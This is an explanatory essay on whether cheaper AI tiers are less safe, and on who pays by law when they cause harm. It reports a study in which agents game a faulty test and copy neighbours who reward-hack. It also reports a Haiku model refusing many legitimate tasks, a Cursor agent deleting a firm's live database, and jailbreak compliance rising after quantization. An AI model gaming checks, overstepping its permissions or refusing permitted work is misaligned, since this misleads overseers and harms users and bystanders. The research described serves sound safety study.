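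In a smaller test with legitimate tasks, such as paying an authorised invoice, the premium models completed 88% and the budget models 73%, so the premium models didn't get their low rates of harmful actions by refusing everything. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, taking no harmful actions but completing only 61 of 110 legitimate tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro also took no harmful actions and completed all 110.

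Some of the apparent effect of price probably comes from who made the model and when. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B had the highest rate, 46%. The company's newer Qwen3.5-9B cost about a ninth as much and had a rate of 2.5%. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* tested nine models in mental-health conversations and also found large differences between makers. Newer versions generally behaved better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok models.

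These figures cover only requests for something wrong, so they aren't failure rates for ordinary work. Another AI model, o4-mini, graded the trials and agreed with a human on 89% of 83 Portuguese cases. Most of the lowest rates hardly depend on that grading, because the models with those rates rarely used the tools.

### What the deployer can change for free

In half of their trials, Bonás and colleagues included an instruction to evaluate each request carefully and refuse anything unethical, illegal or harmful. The overall rate of harmful actions was 2.76% with the instruction and 13.64% without it, so a few sentences that any deployer could add at almost no cost prevented about four in five harmful actions.

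Pressure from the user made a smaller difference. Without the ethical instructions, a claim that someone had already approved the action raised the rate from 12.27% to 15.10%. Telling the model that everyone in the office did it lowered the rate to 10.68%.

Some models acted harmfully much more often in some languages than in others. Even with the ethical instructions, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the cheapest of the 30, acted harmfully in 1.23% of English requests and 40.22% of Hindi ones. A deployer that tested it only in English would not have discovered the problem in Hindi. The budget tier's overall rate was 0.81% in English and 8.43% in Hindi, with Llama 3.1 8B accounting for more than half of the Hindi figure. The premium tier's rate was no higher than 0.05% in any language. But the differences between languages within each tier weren't statistically significant, and nobody systematically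 checked Claude's translations, so odd wording may explain part of the gap.

Reading a model's replies won't reliably reveal these failures. Llama 4 Scout carried out 231 harmful requests, and in 137 of those cases it also refused or objected.

### Different failures give different rankings

An agent can also cause trouble by misunderstanding its tools, even when nobody has asked it to do anything wrong. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, planted decoys among the tools of eight models. Some decoys returned out-of-date information, and others required a password the agent didn't have. The most effective decoys were described as having capabilities the task didn't need. For example, when asked to convert five miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 chose an "advanced" converter described as having research-grade accuracy over the ordinary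 one.

| Model | Place in the study's ranking | Share of tool calls that went to decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Top | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Middle | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Middle | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Top | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Top | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Small | 29.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Middle | 31.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Small | 37.8% |

Anand and Chattaraj conclude that a model's rank doesn't predict its safety. That is fair for the six commercial models, where the maker seems to matter more than rank. Google's cheaper Flash did slightly better than Pro, though the difference is within the margin of error. But the two small models were among the three worst, so rank had some predictive value.

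GPT-4.1's results show why one safety test isn't enough. It carried out only 1.5% of the harmful requests in Lumen-bench, but nearly a third of its tool calls here went to decoys.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found a much sharper divide when models bargained over supply contracts. They tested a flagship, a mid-tier and a basic model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and told every model to reject any deal that would lose money. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, one side accepted a losing deal in 19.2% of negotiations between basic models, 0.6% between mid-tier models and none between flagships.

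Almost all the losing deals came from two older models, GPT-4o mini (a rate of 36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). Unlike the other seven, these two don't reason at length before answering. Google's basic model does, and its rate was only 2.9%. The difference may therefore come from reasoning or age, and the study ranked models by capability, not price. A deployer could prevent many of these losses with a short program that calculates the expected profit before the agent signs.

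Even a flagship model can be a poor choice for a particular job. When Alibaba's Qwen3-Max sold to other companies' flagships, it almost never lost money, but it kept only 27% of the gains from the deal, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% in the same role.

### Cheaper copies of the same model

All of these studies compare different models. A provider can also cut costs by compressing a model. A 4-bit copy takes up about a quarter of the original's space and is usually almost as capable, but it may not be as safe.

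In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether quality scores are a reliable guide to safety in compressed copies of six small models. In nine cases, a standard quality score improved or fell by less than two points, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a copy of Llama 3.2 1B whose quality score had gone up. A provider that checked only quality could have approved all nine.

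But compression doesn't always make a model less safe. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested three other small models. A 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 35% of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training), compared with 45% for the original. The copy also refused more harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. A 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B was more likely than the original to continue a harmful answer when Kaya supplied the first few words. The third model showed no significant change.

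Kadadekar also tested Llama 3.2 3B, with two other compression methods and different prompts, and those copies refused harmful requests 21 and 23 percentage points less often than the original. Kaya's control experiment helps explain how compression can make the same model either safer or less safe. Kaya changed the models' numbers by the same amount as 4-bit compression does, but in a random pattern, and on average this had little effect. The effect of compression depends on the particular pattern of rounding errors, which differs between methods, so a provider has to test each compressed copy separately.

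Milder compression seems safer. Neither Kaya nor Kadadekar found much change in 8-bit copies. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that three models, when compressed to 3 bits, gave stereotyped answers to 6% to 21% of the test questions they had previously answered without bias. Kaya's and Kadadekar's models had at most about 7 billion parameters, so these results may not hold for the much larger models that leading providers sell.

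### Free accounts, other hosts and the API

Companies that host the same open model can differ in price, compression and safety filters, according to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026). *DiFR* (2025) compared five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with an uncompressed copy and found that their outputs differed from the copy's by varying amounts. This suggests that the hosts used different settings, but not that any of them was less safe. Unofficial resellers may also supply a different model from the one they name. *KBF* flagged 12 of 42 reseller services as not matching the named model, and ten of the 12 were supposed to be expensive Claude models.

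A company's AI model can respond differently through its API than in its consumer app. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* compared five chatbots on 30 prompts. On one question that clinicians considered very high-risk, Claude and Grok answered directly in all 100 attempts through the API. In the consumer apps, Claude never answered directly and Grok did so 16 times. These results don't compare prices, but they are a warning to deployers, who may assume that the API has the protections they have seen in the app.

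The most direct comparison of free and paid access comes from Failure-First, a project that tests how easily AI models produce harmful output. It sent the same prompts to free and paid versions of several models through OpenRouter. DeepSeek R1 complied with 12 of 18 harmful prompts on the free version and 3 on the paid one. Devstral complied with 6 of 16 on the free version and none on the paid one. But two other models complied more often on the paid version.

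Failure-First also withdrew a larger claim about Llama 3.3 70B, because in 29 of the 45 cases where only the free version seemed to comply, the paid version returned an empty reply rather than a refusal. The DeepSeek gap is unlikely to be chance, but it is one result from one intermediary. It can't show whether the cause was compression, different instructions or a missing filter, let alone whether anyone made the free version worse to protect sales of the paid one.

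Two medical studies favour paid chatbots, but they also don't show whether cheaper systems are less safe, because they compared different models and measured the quality of answers, not how often the models did something harmful. In *Performance of large language models on sleep medicine certification examination*, premium models scored 5 to 9 points higher than free or cheaper ones from the same company. In *Evaluation of AI Chatbot Responses to a Standardized Patient Query*, paid chatbots had a median score of 42 for the quality of their health information, against 33 for free ones, but the test used a single patient's question.

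### When the average improves but fewer answers are good

A provider can also lower its costs by sending only some requests to an expensive model. *FairTutor* (Xu, 2026) tried this with 50 invented questions from school pupils, using Qwen3-8B as the cheap tutor and GPT-5 as the premium one. A simple router sent GPT-5 the questions marked as hard and left the rest with Qwen.

Compared with using Qwen for everything, the router raised the average quality score from 4.40 to 4.54 out of 5. But the number of answers that scored within half a point of GPT-5's fell from 39 to 36 out of 50. Nine answers dropped out of that range, eight of them to easy or medium questions. The router had left those eight questions with Qwen, so the same model had probably given a worse answer on another attempt. The drop of three could easily be chance, but a provider that published only the average would have hidden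 it.

Averages can hide differences in safety in the same way. Suppose a deployer uses Llama 3.1 8B, and a tenth of the wrongful requests it receives are in Hindi and the rest are in English. At the rates in Lumen-bench, the model would carry out about 5% of all these requests, which is four times its rate in English and an eighth of its rate in Hindi.

Xu's more careful system had the cheap model check every answer, rewrite some of the weak ones and pass the remaining failures to GPT-5. Of the 50 answers, 46 scored within half a point of GPT-5's, at 28% of the cost. With a stricter threshold, all 50 were that close, at about a third of the cost. GPT-5 graded the answers and had written some of them, but a second AI judge ranked the systems in the same order. A cheap service can therefore come close to an expensive one if the provider pays for the right checks, but buyers can't tell from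 the price whether it does.

### What the price tells a buyer

For a buyer who can't run any tests, a high price is some protection against the worst models. Every model in Lumen-bench's premium tier had a harmful-action rate of 1.5% or less, while 14 of the 24 cheaper models had higher rates.

A buyer who can test models has much less reason to rely on price. At the prices Bonás and colleagues recorded, the tokens for all 6,480 trials of Gemma 4 31B cost only about $2.60, not counting grading. A shop could run a similar test on several cheap models and might find one that behaves as well as a premium model. It should test through the host it intends to buy from and look for the failures that would hurt it most. If the shop's agent issues refunds, how often a model discriminates against job candidates is weak evidence of how often it will pay the wrong person.

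## Does tiering shift harm onto cheaper users and bystanders?

Tiering can shift harm onto both buyers of cheap tiers and bystanders. Someone who buys a cheap tier accepts more failures in return for a lower price, which is a fair bargain if they understand the risk. The extra failures can also harm bystanders, who get no discount, and the buyer may have no reason to consider their losses when choosing a tier. The amount of harm this causes in practice is hard to estimate because the main studies of AI incidents don't sort them by price or tier.

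### When a cheap tier is a fair bargain

In *The Economics of Product Safety* (1973), the economist Walter Oi treated the full price of a product as its purchase price plus the buyer's expected accident losses. People who lose little from an accident can therefore sensibly choose a riskier version. Suppose a strict tier costs $0.50 more per task than a cheap one and cuts failures from 1% to 0.1%. A business that loses $20 per failure would spend an extra $0.50 per task to avoid $0.18 in expected losses, so a rule forcing it to upgrade would make it worse off.

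This assumes that the buyer knows the failure rate, bears the losses and has a real choice. A clinic that runs 10,000 tasks a month and can't afford another $5,000 for the strict tier has little choice, even if each failure costs it far more than $20. But banning the cheap tier would leave the clinic without the agent unless somebody else paid the difference.

Buyers who misjudge the cheap tier's failure rate can buy too little protection or too much. A business that loses $200 per failure should upgrade, because the strict tier would save it $1.80 a task for an extra 50 cents. If it believes the cheap tier fails only 0.3% of the time, it will expect to save just 40 cents and will decline. A business that loses $20 per failure might believe the cheap tier fails 5% of the time and pay for protection it doesn't need.

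Michael Spence analysed such mistakes in *Consumer Misperceptions, Product Failure and Producer Liability* (1977). When buyers misjudge a product, the seller gets paid for the reliability they perceive rather than what it delivers. Suppose the provider could halve the cheap tier's failure rate for 20 cents a task. That would be worth $1 a task to the business that loses $200 per failure. But if the business still believed the rate was 0.3%, it wouldn't pay the extra 20 cents, and the provider would have no reason to make the improvement.

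A published failure rate would help, but a buyer could still misjudge the rate it will see in its own use, since a model that behaves well in English may behave badly in Hindi. People may also overestimate how well businesses manage these risks. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap is only suggestive. Some businesses may be too cautious, since about 60% of business leaders in a third survey said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI for fear of errors.

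### When a stranger bears most of the loss

Now suppose a failure on either tier costs the buyer $10 and a stranger $90, perhaps because the agent cancels the stranger's hotel booking. The table shows the average losses per task.

| | Cheap tier | Strict tier | Saved by upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's loss | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.09 |
| Stranger's loss | $0.90 | $0.09 | $0.81 |
| Total | $1.00 | $0.10 | $0.90 |

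The buyer would have to spend 50 cents to save 9, so it keeps the cheap tier. Upgrading would save the buyer and the stranger 90 cents in total, or 40 cents after paying for the strict tier. In principle, the stranger could pay the buyer 60 cents a task to upgrade, and both would come out ahead. But strangers usually don't know that the agent exists until it has harmed them, and the buyer doesn't know in advance which strangers the agent will harm.

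The cheap tier can also be unfair to strangers when it costs less overall. If the stranger's loss were $40 instead of $90, upgrading would save the buyer and the stranger a total of 45 cents a task in losses, which is less than the upgrade costs. By staying on the cheap tier, the buyer would save 41 cents a task and the stranger would lose an extra 36 cents. The stranger never agreed to this and doesn't share in the savings, though an economist might call it efficient.

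In the original example, the buyer would upgrade if it had to pay for the whole harm. Each failure would then cost it $100, so the 50-cent upgrade would save it 90 cents. But this works only if the buyer expects to pay for more than half of the strangers' losses. If exactly half of the strangers won compensation, a failure would cost the buyer $55 on average. Upgrading would then save it 49.5 cents, so the cheap tier would again be slightly more attractive.

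### Buyers who can't pay

Compensation also fails as an incentive if the buyer doesn't have the money. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell showed that people who could cause more harm than they can pay for tend to take too little care, because they can't lose more than they own. They also have less reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses they would never have paid.

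The $90 in the example could be an average. Suppose one failure in 1,000 costs a stranger $90,000 and the rest cost strangers nothing. A business with $20,000 can lose no more than that, which averages $20 per failure. Adding its own $10 loss brings the average to $30. Upgrading would then save it 27 cents, too little to justify the upgrade, so it keeps the cheap tier, and the victim gets at most $20,000 of the $90,000. Any business with less than about $45,600 would make the same choice, even if the law held it fully responsible.

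One remedy is to require insurance, as most places do for drivers. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that compulsory cover for AI developers or deployers could guarantee victims a minimum of protection. Its effect on the buyer's choice would depend on the premium. In the example, strangers' claims would cost the insurer 90 cents a task on the cheap tier and 9 cents on the strict one. If the insurer passed on that difference, the buyer would upgrade. If it charged the same premium for both tiers, the buyer would keep the cheap one, but victims would still be paid.

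### Who invests in safety

The example takes the two tiers as given. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines how much companies would spend on safety. In its model, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. When the chatbot gives bad advice, the firm faces penalties or damage to its reputation, but the provider suffers no direct loss.

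The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm decides how much training to add, and finally the firms compete for customers. Training reduces accidents, but each extra example helps less than the last. Each firm aims for a total amount of training equal to

$$k_m=\left(\frac{\beta\, b\, A}{\lambda}\right)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}},$$

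where $b$ measures the cost of the accidents that training could prevent, $\beta$ how quickly training prevents them, $A$ how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs, and $\lambda$ the price of one training example. The firm adds only what the provider hasn't already done. If the provider does a little less, the firms therefore do more and the total stays the same. This suggests that a cheap tier needn't lead to a less safe service, provided the buyer can do the missing work and pays for the accidents.

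Tsoy finds that the firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer firm has lower costs and wins customers from its rivals, so part of its gain is their loss. In the model, with five firms whose products are partial substitutes ($\gamma=0.5$), each firm's profit is 2.3 times as sensitive to its costs as it would be if the industry acted together. But by Tsoy's measure of market welfare, which also counts what customers gain from the products, these five firms would invest slightly too little. They would invest too much only if there were more than seven of them.

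The provider is more likely to underinvest. Its training helps every firm, but the provider recovers only part of the benefit through fees. Suppose it gets half the gain in each negotiation, and the value of its training to the firms grows with the square root of the amount of training. When the firms are also doing some training, the provider does only about a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but each one negotiates alone. The shortfall is larger if the provider charges by the token, as providers usually do with businesses, instead of by subscription.

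Competition may not protect strangers, because their losses affect a firm in the model only if they lead to a penalty or lost business. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do even to customers. If firms paid for only a tenth of the harm, as the buyer does in the $10 and $90 example, making them pay for all of it would raise $b$ tenfold. With $\beta=1$, each firm would then aim for about 3.2 times as much training. A firm can therefore invest more than is best for the industry but still far less than it would if it had to pay for the harm to strangers.

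Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks. The model covers small, common errors that become rarer in a predictable way as training increases, and rare disasters might not follow the same pattern. Firms would also have less reason to prevent a disaster than the model implies, since the damage could easily exceed everything they own.

### When one agent's failure leads to others

A failure can also spread from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, in which an agent passes an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. The agents had to solve programming problems that came with a faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

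Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Over five rounds, each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In the networks where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds.

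The agents probably copied their neighbours. That comparison alone doesn't prove it, but in Vaid's smaller experiments, adding a single accepted cheat to the record of a team's past work raised cheating from 9% to 86% among agents using GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% among those using GPT-5.6 Terra.

One business's cheap agent could therefore make another business's expensive agent less reliable. At Vaid's rates, a cheating agent with six neighbours would lead about 2.5 more of them to cheat. This is probably an overestimate, since some agents in the 44% had several cheating neighbours. A guarantee that covered only the first agent would miss most of the failures. The buyer of the strict tier would also have paid for a failure rate that the provider measured with the agent working alone. Vaid didn't mix cheap and expensive models in one network, so nobody knows how large this effect would be.

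Even when a reviewer catches a cheat, other agents who see it may cheat too. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing them. Warnings prevented more cheating. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one honest agent posted a warning, 12 did, and after a second warning, 2 did. But when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

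Some models seem to resist the influence. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so a provider could choose a resistant model for its strict tier. Cheating in the networks also didn't carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Every task was a programming problem with one broken test, which differs from issuing refunds or booking hotels.

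### Whom the recorded incidents harmed

*RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes the broadest recent study of AI incidents and lawsuits, in which Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the RAND Corporation examined 713 public incidents involving generative AI and 249 lawsuits. Most of the incidents (599, or 84%) involved misinformation or deepfakes, which are fake images or recordings of real people. Developers were accused of violating intellectual property or training their models improperly in 150 of the lawsuits (60%).

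Most of these victims were probably third parties. A person whose face appears in a deepfake usually didn't choose the tool that made it, and an author whose book ended up in the training data may never have used the model. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) provides more direct evidence, finding that most of the incidents it studied harmed people who hadn't interacted with the AI system. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) reports that the victim in incidents involving children is often neither the account holder nor the user.

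But this is mostly a different problem from the one in the $10 and $90 example. Someone who makes a deepfake wants the system to produce it, so a lower rate of accidental failure wouldn't protect the victim. A tier with better safeguards against misuse might, but people who want deepfakes would avoid it. Collecting money from them is also difficult, as it is from a business that has none, because they can be hard to find. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) notes that users can create deepfakes anonymously. In a separate analysis of about 1,400 incidents, PPC Land's *Most AI harm comes from software not robots* reports that unknown scammers were the largest group of deployers, at 15.1%.

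The harm that tiering is most likely to cause is an ordinary business's agent making a mistake that hurts an outsider. Any such cases in the data must be among the remaining 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, writes that businesses deploying AI "barely register in the data yet". That may be because such mistakes are rare, or because few of them become public.

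There is some evidence that harms from AI failures go unrecorded. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compared AI incidents with opinions from US federal courts. System failures and limitations made up 26% of the incidents but had no clear counterpart in the opinions. Victims may have settled, sued in state courts or decided that their losses were too small to pursue. The insurer Allianz says that AI losses are often classed as something else, such as cyber or product liability. Michael Daum, who leads its AI claims centre, calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg" (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*). Allianz sells insurance, so it has an interest in people believing this.

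The lawsuit figures also vary by source. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re counted more than 700 American lawsuits related to generative AI from 2020 to 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Patent and copyright claims together made up only 23% of them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that harm from scams and fake intimate images is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe it is.

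A falling failure rate might not help third parties, because their losses depend on the total number of failures. Trout and colleagues built rough indices of AI incidents and AI use from public data. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents per use fell by around 80%, but use grew about 19-fold, so the number of incidents still nearly quadrupled. They take the falling rate as a sign that AI is becoming more reliable, though they warn that the incident index mixes real harms with banned accounts and lawsuits. A cheap tier could also increase total failures, because buyers would run tasks that nobody would have paid the strict price for. In the $10 and $90 example, each extra task on the cheap tier costs strangers 90 cents on average, even if it is worth only a few cents to the buyer.

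### The case for tiers

Defenders of tiers can reply that selling only the strict tier would also hurt some people, because some businesses would keep doing the work by hand. Suppose a hotel's clerk wrongly cancels 2% of bookings. A cheap agent that failed on 1% of them would cut guests' losses from $1.80 to $0.90 per task. If the hotel wouldn't pay the extra 50 cents for the strict tier, banning the cheap one would leave its guests worse off.

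Tiers can also end the subsidy that careful users pay to risky ones under a single price, and direct care to the tasks where failures cost most. Suppose buyers have 900 newsletter tasks, on which a failure costs $1, and 100 payment tasks, on which it costs $200. If one agent handles everything and fails 0.5% of the time, the buyers can expect five failures and $104.50 in losses. If the newsletters go to a tier that fails 1% of the time and the payments to one that fails 0.1% of the time, they can expect about nine failures but $29 in losses, a 72% reduction.

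This works only if the tasks that buyers consider unimportant are also unimportant to other people. If each newsletter failure exposed readers' private details and cost them $20, moving the newsletters to the cheap tier would add $90 to the readers' losses, which is more than the $75.50 the buyers saved.

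## Who must pay by law when a cheap tier causes harm?

The business that used the cheap tier is usually the easiest to sue, and its contract with the AI provider does not protect it from claims by people outside that contract. Whether a victim can also sue the provider depends largely on the kind of loss. American and European law provide compensation for injuries much more readily than for lost money, so victims who lose only money through an agent's mistake are the most likely to go uncompensated.

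### What a contract can't do

A contract binds only the parties who agreed to it. A business can agree to accept an agent "as is" and to claim no more than a year's fees, but a passer-by harmed by the agent agreed to neither term. In the nineteenth century this rule mostly protected manufacturers, because courts held that people who had no contract with the manufacturer couldn't sue it over a badly made product. New York's highest court rejected that approach in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), letting a driver sue the maker of a car with a defective wheel even though he had bought the car from a dealer.

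Suppose a property manager uses a cheap AI agent to sort tenants' repair requests, and the agent closes a report of a faulty boiler as a duplicate. The boiler leaks carbon monoxide, which poisons a tenant and a visiting friend. The fire service closes the street, so the café next door loses a day's takings. The table shows the claims the tenant, the friend and the café would typically have in the United States.

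| Who loses, and what | Claim against the property manager | Claim against the AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant: health and a hotel bill | Breach of the lease, or negligence | Negligence or product liability, if the tenant can prove it |
| Visitor: health | Negligence | Negligence or product liability, if the visitor can prove it |
| Café: a day's takings | Usually none | Usually none |
| Property manager: what it pays the others | None | Breach of contract, up to the liability cap |

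The contract between the provider and the property manager can't remove the visitor's claim, but it may determine which company finally bears the cost. If the visitor wins $300,000 from the provider, an indemnity clause may let the provider recover that money from the property manager.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has rewritten its product liability law to cover software. Under the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), manufacturers must compensate people harmed by defective products even if the manufacturers took reasonable care. Pliauskaite notes in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024) that products include AI systems and software that customers use online.

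The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Older products stay under the 1985 law unless a later update changes them substantially.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must ask what the public at large is entitled to expect, regardless of what a particular buyer was told. They consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it, and whether it can keep learning after release.

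The directive covers three kinds of damage:

- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use professionally.

Victims can also claim the financial losses that follow from such damage, such as wages lost during an illness. The old €500 threshold for property damage disappears, as Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung*. But only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for purely financial loss, discrimination or invasions of privacy alone. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive wouldn't shift those losses to the bank.

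If the boiler case happened in the EU, the poisoned visitor could therefore claim from the AI provider without proving carelessness, while the café and the property manager could not. The visitor would still have to show that the agent was defective and caused the poisoning, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the provider to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the provider refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

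No contract can exclude or limit this liability towards the injured person. An "as is" clause or a $100 cap would not affect the visitor's claim, or even the claim of a consumer who had accepted those terms.

The law may not cover bad advice. Under the directive, information isn't a product, and in *Krone* (2021), decided under the old law, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper with a harmful health tip wasn't a defective product. An agent that closes a repair request does more than supply information, but a provider could argue that a chatbot's false statement about a drug dose is like the newspaper's tip.

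The directive takes effect through national laws, and many of these are late. About a third of the 27 member states had published draft bills by June 2026, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). German rules covering apps and AI start on 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Januschewsky reports that Austria's government still hadn't put a bill before parliament on 4 December, so at least one country will almost certainly miss the deadline. Until Austria passes its law, a victim there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a company, but might be able to sue the state for the delay.

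The café would have to rely on ordinary national law, which varies. French law, for example, is more willing than German law to compensate for purely financial loss. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Stanciuc reported that EU lawmakers were divided over bringing such rules back (*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

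### Negligence and defects in American law

To win a negligence claim in the United States, a victim must show that the defendant had a duty to take care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the harm by that failure. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant fails to take reasonable care by skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

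Suppose the strict tier costs the property manager 50 cents more per request and cuts failures from 1% to 0.1%. By Hand's test, the manager should have bought it if

$$0.50 < (0.01-0.001)\times L,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad L > \$56,$$

where $L$ is the average loss from a failure, including losses to strangers. Courts rarely do this sum explicitly, but published failure rates would make it unusually easy. If the average loss were only $40, choosing the cheap tier would be reasonable, and the visitor might get nothing from the manager for the choice of tier, however serious the poisoning.

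The visitor would also have to show that the strict tier would probably have prevented this mistake, and courts usually require a likelihood above one half. That is easy to show if the strict tier prevents nine failures in ten. But if it only cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.6%, it would prevent four in ten. No victim could then win on that figure alone, even though the manager's choice would have caused 40% of the failures.

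Product liability is a separate claim. In most states, the seller of a defective product can be liable even if the seller was careful. But when the alleged defect is in the design, many states require the victim to identify a reasonable, safer alternative design. The provider's own strict tier could qualify as that alternative.

Courts haven't settled whether an AI system counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed over the design of a chatbot app, though not over the ideas in its replies. The ruling came early in the case and didn't decide whether the app was defective.

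The café's problem is the economic loss rule, which generally prevents people from suing in negligence when they have lost only money. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover income they lost when a huge gas leak drove residents away, because the leak hadn't injured anyone at those businesses or damaged their property. Courts worry that without this rule, one accident could lead to an almost unlimited number of claims. That concern is strong for AI, because one bad update could disrupt thousands of businesses and all their customers.

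The rule also stops many buyers from avoiding the terms of their contracts. If an agent costs a business money without damaging anything else, the business usually must rely on its agreement with the provider. The Uniform Commercial Code, which almost every state has adopted for sales of goods, lets sellers exclude implied warranties with words such as "as is" and limit what they pay, unless the limit is unconscionable. Courts often apply these rules to software, though less consistently to online services, and usually uphold such terms between businesses.

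### When the victim sues over a decision

Customers are more likely than strangers to recover money they lose by relying on a business's false information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt booked a flight after a grandmother's death because the airline's chatbot said customers could claim a bereavement discount after booking. Air Canada refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned only the company using the chatbot and its customer.

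Some American states have since ruled out similar defences by statute. A California law in force since 1 January 2026, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the AI wasn't the cause or that someone else was also at fault. Since October, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

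*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether people can sue the company that supplies the AI. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. Every company rejected him, often within minutes. He sued Workday but none of the employers.

Federal law forbids discrimination by employers and their agents, meaning those who act on their behalf. In July 2024, a federal court in California held that Workday could be such an agent because its customers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to it, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). Applicants don't need a contract with Workday to make this claim, and the economic loss rule doesn't block it because the claim comes from a statute.

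No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated. In mid-2026, the court largely refused another request to dismiss the case (Fellows, 2026, *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*). More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, and on 10 November Workday asked the court to break up that group (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*). Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them, and that applicants describe the same outcomes from the 112 employers that switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that didn't. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

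Chang argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that the law should distinguish vendors whose software takes part in the decision from those that only supply a tool, such as a database with no scoring. By that test, a company that sells rankings of job applicants would be exposed to liability whichever tier the employer bought, but the company that supplies the underlying general-purpose model might not be.

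### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The case shows how difficult it can be to recover money after an agent's mistake, though it isn't an example of a cheap tier failing. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, stresses that the agent used the most expensive model tier.

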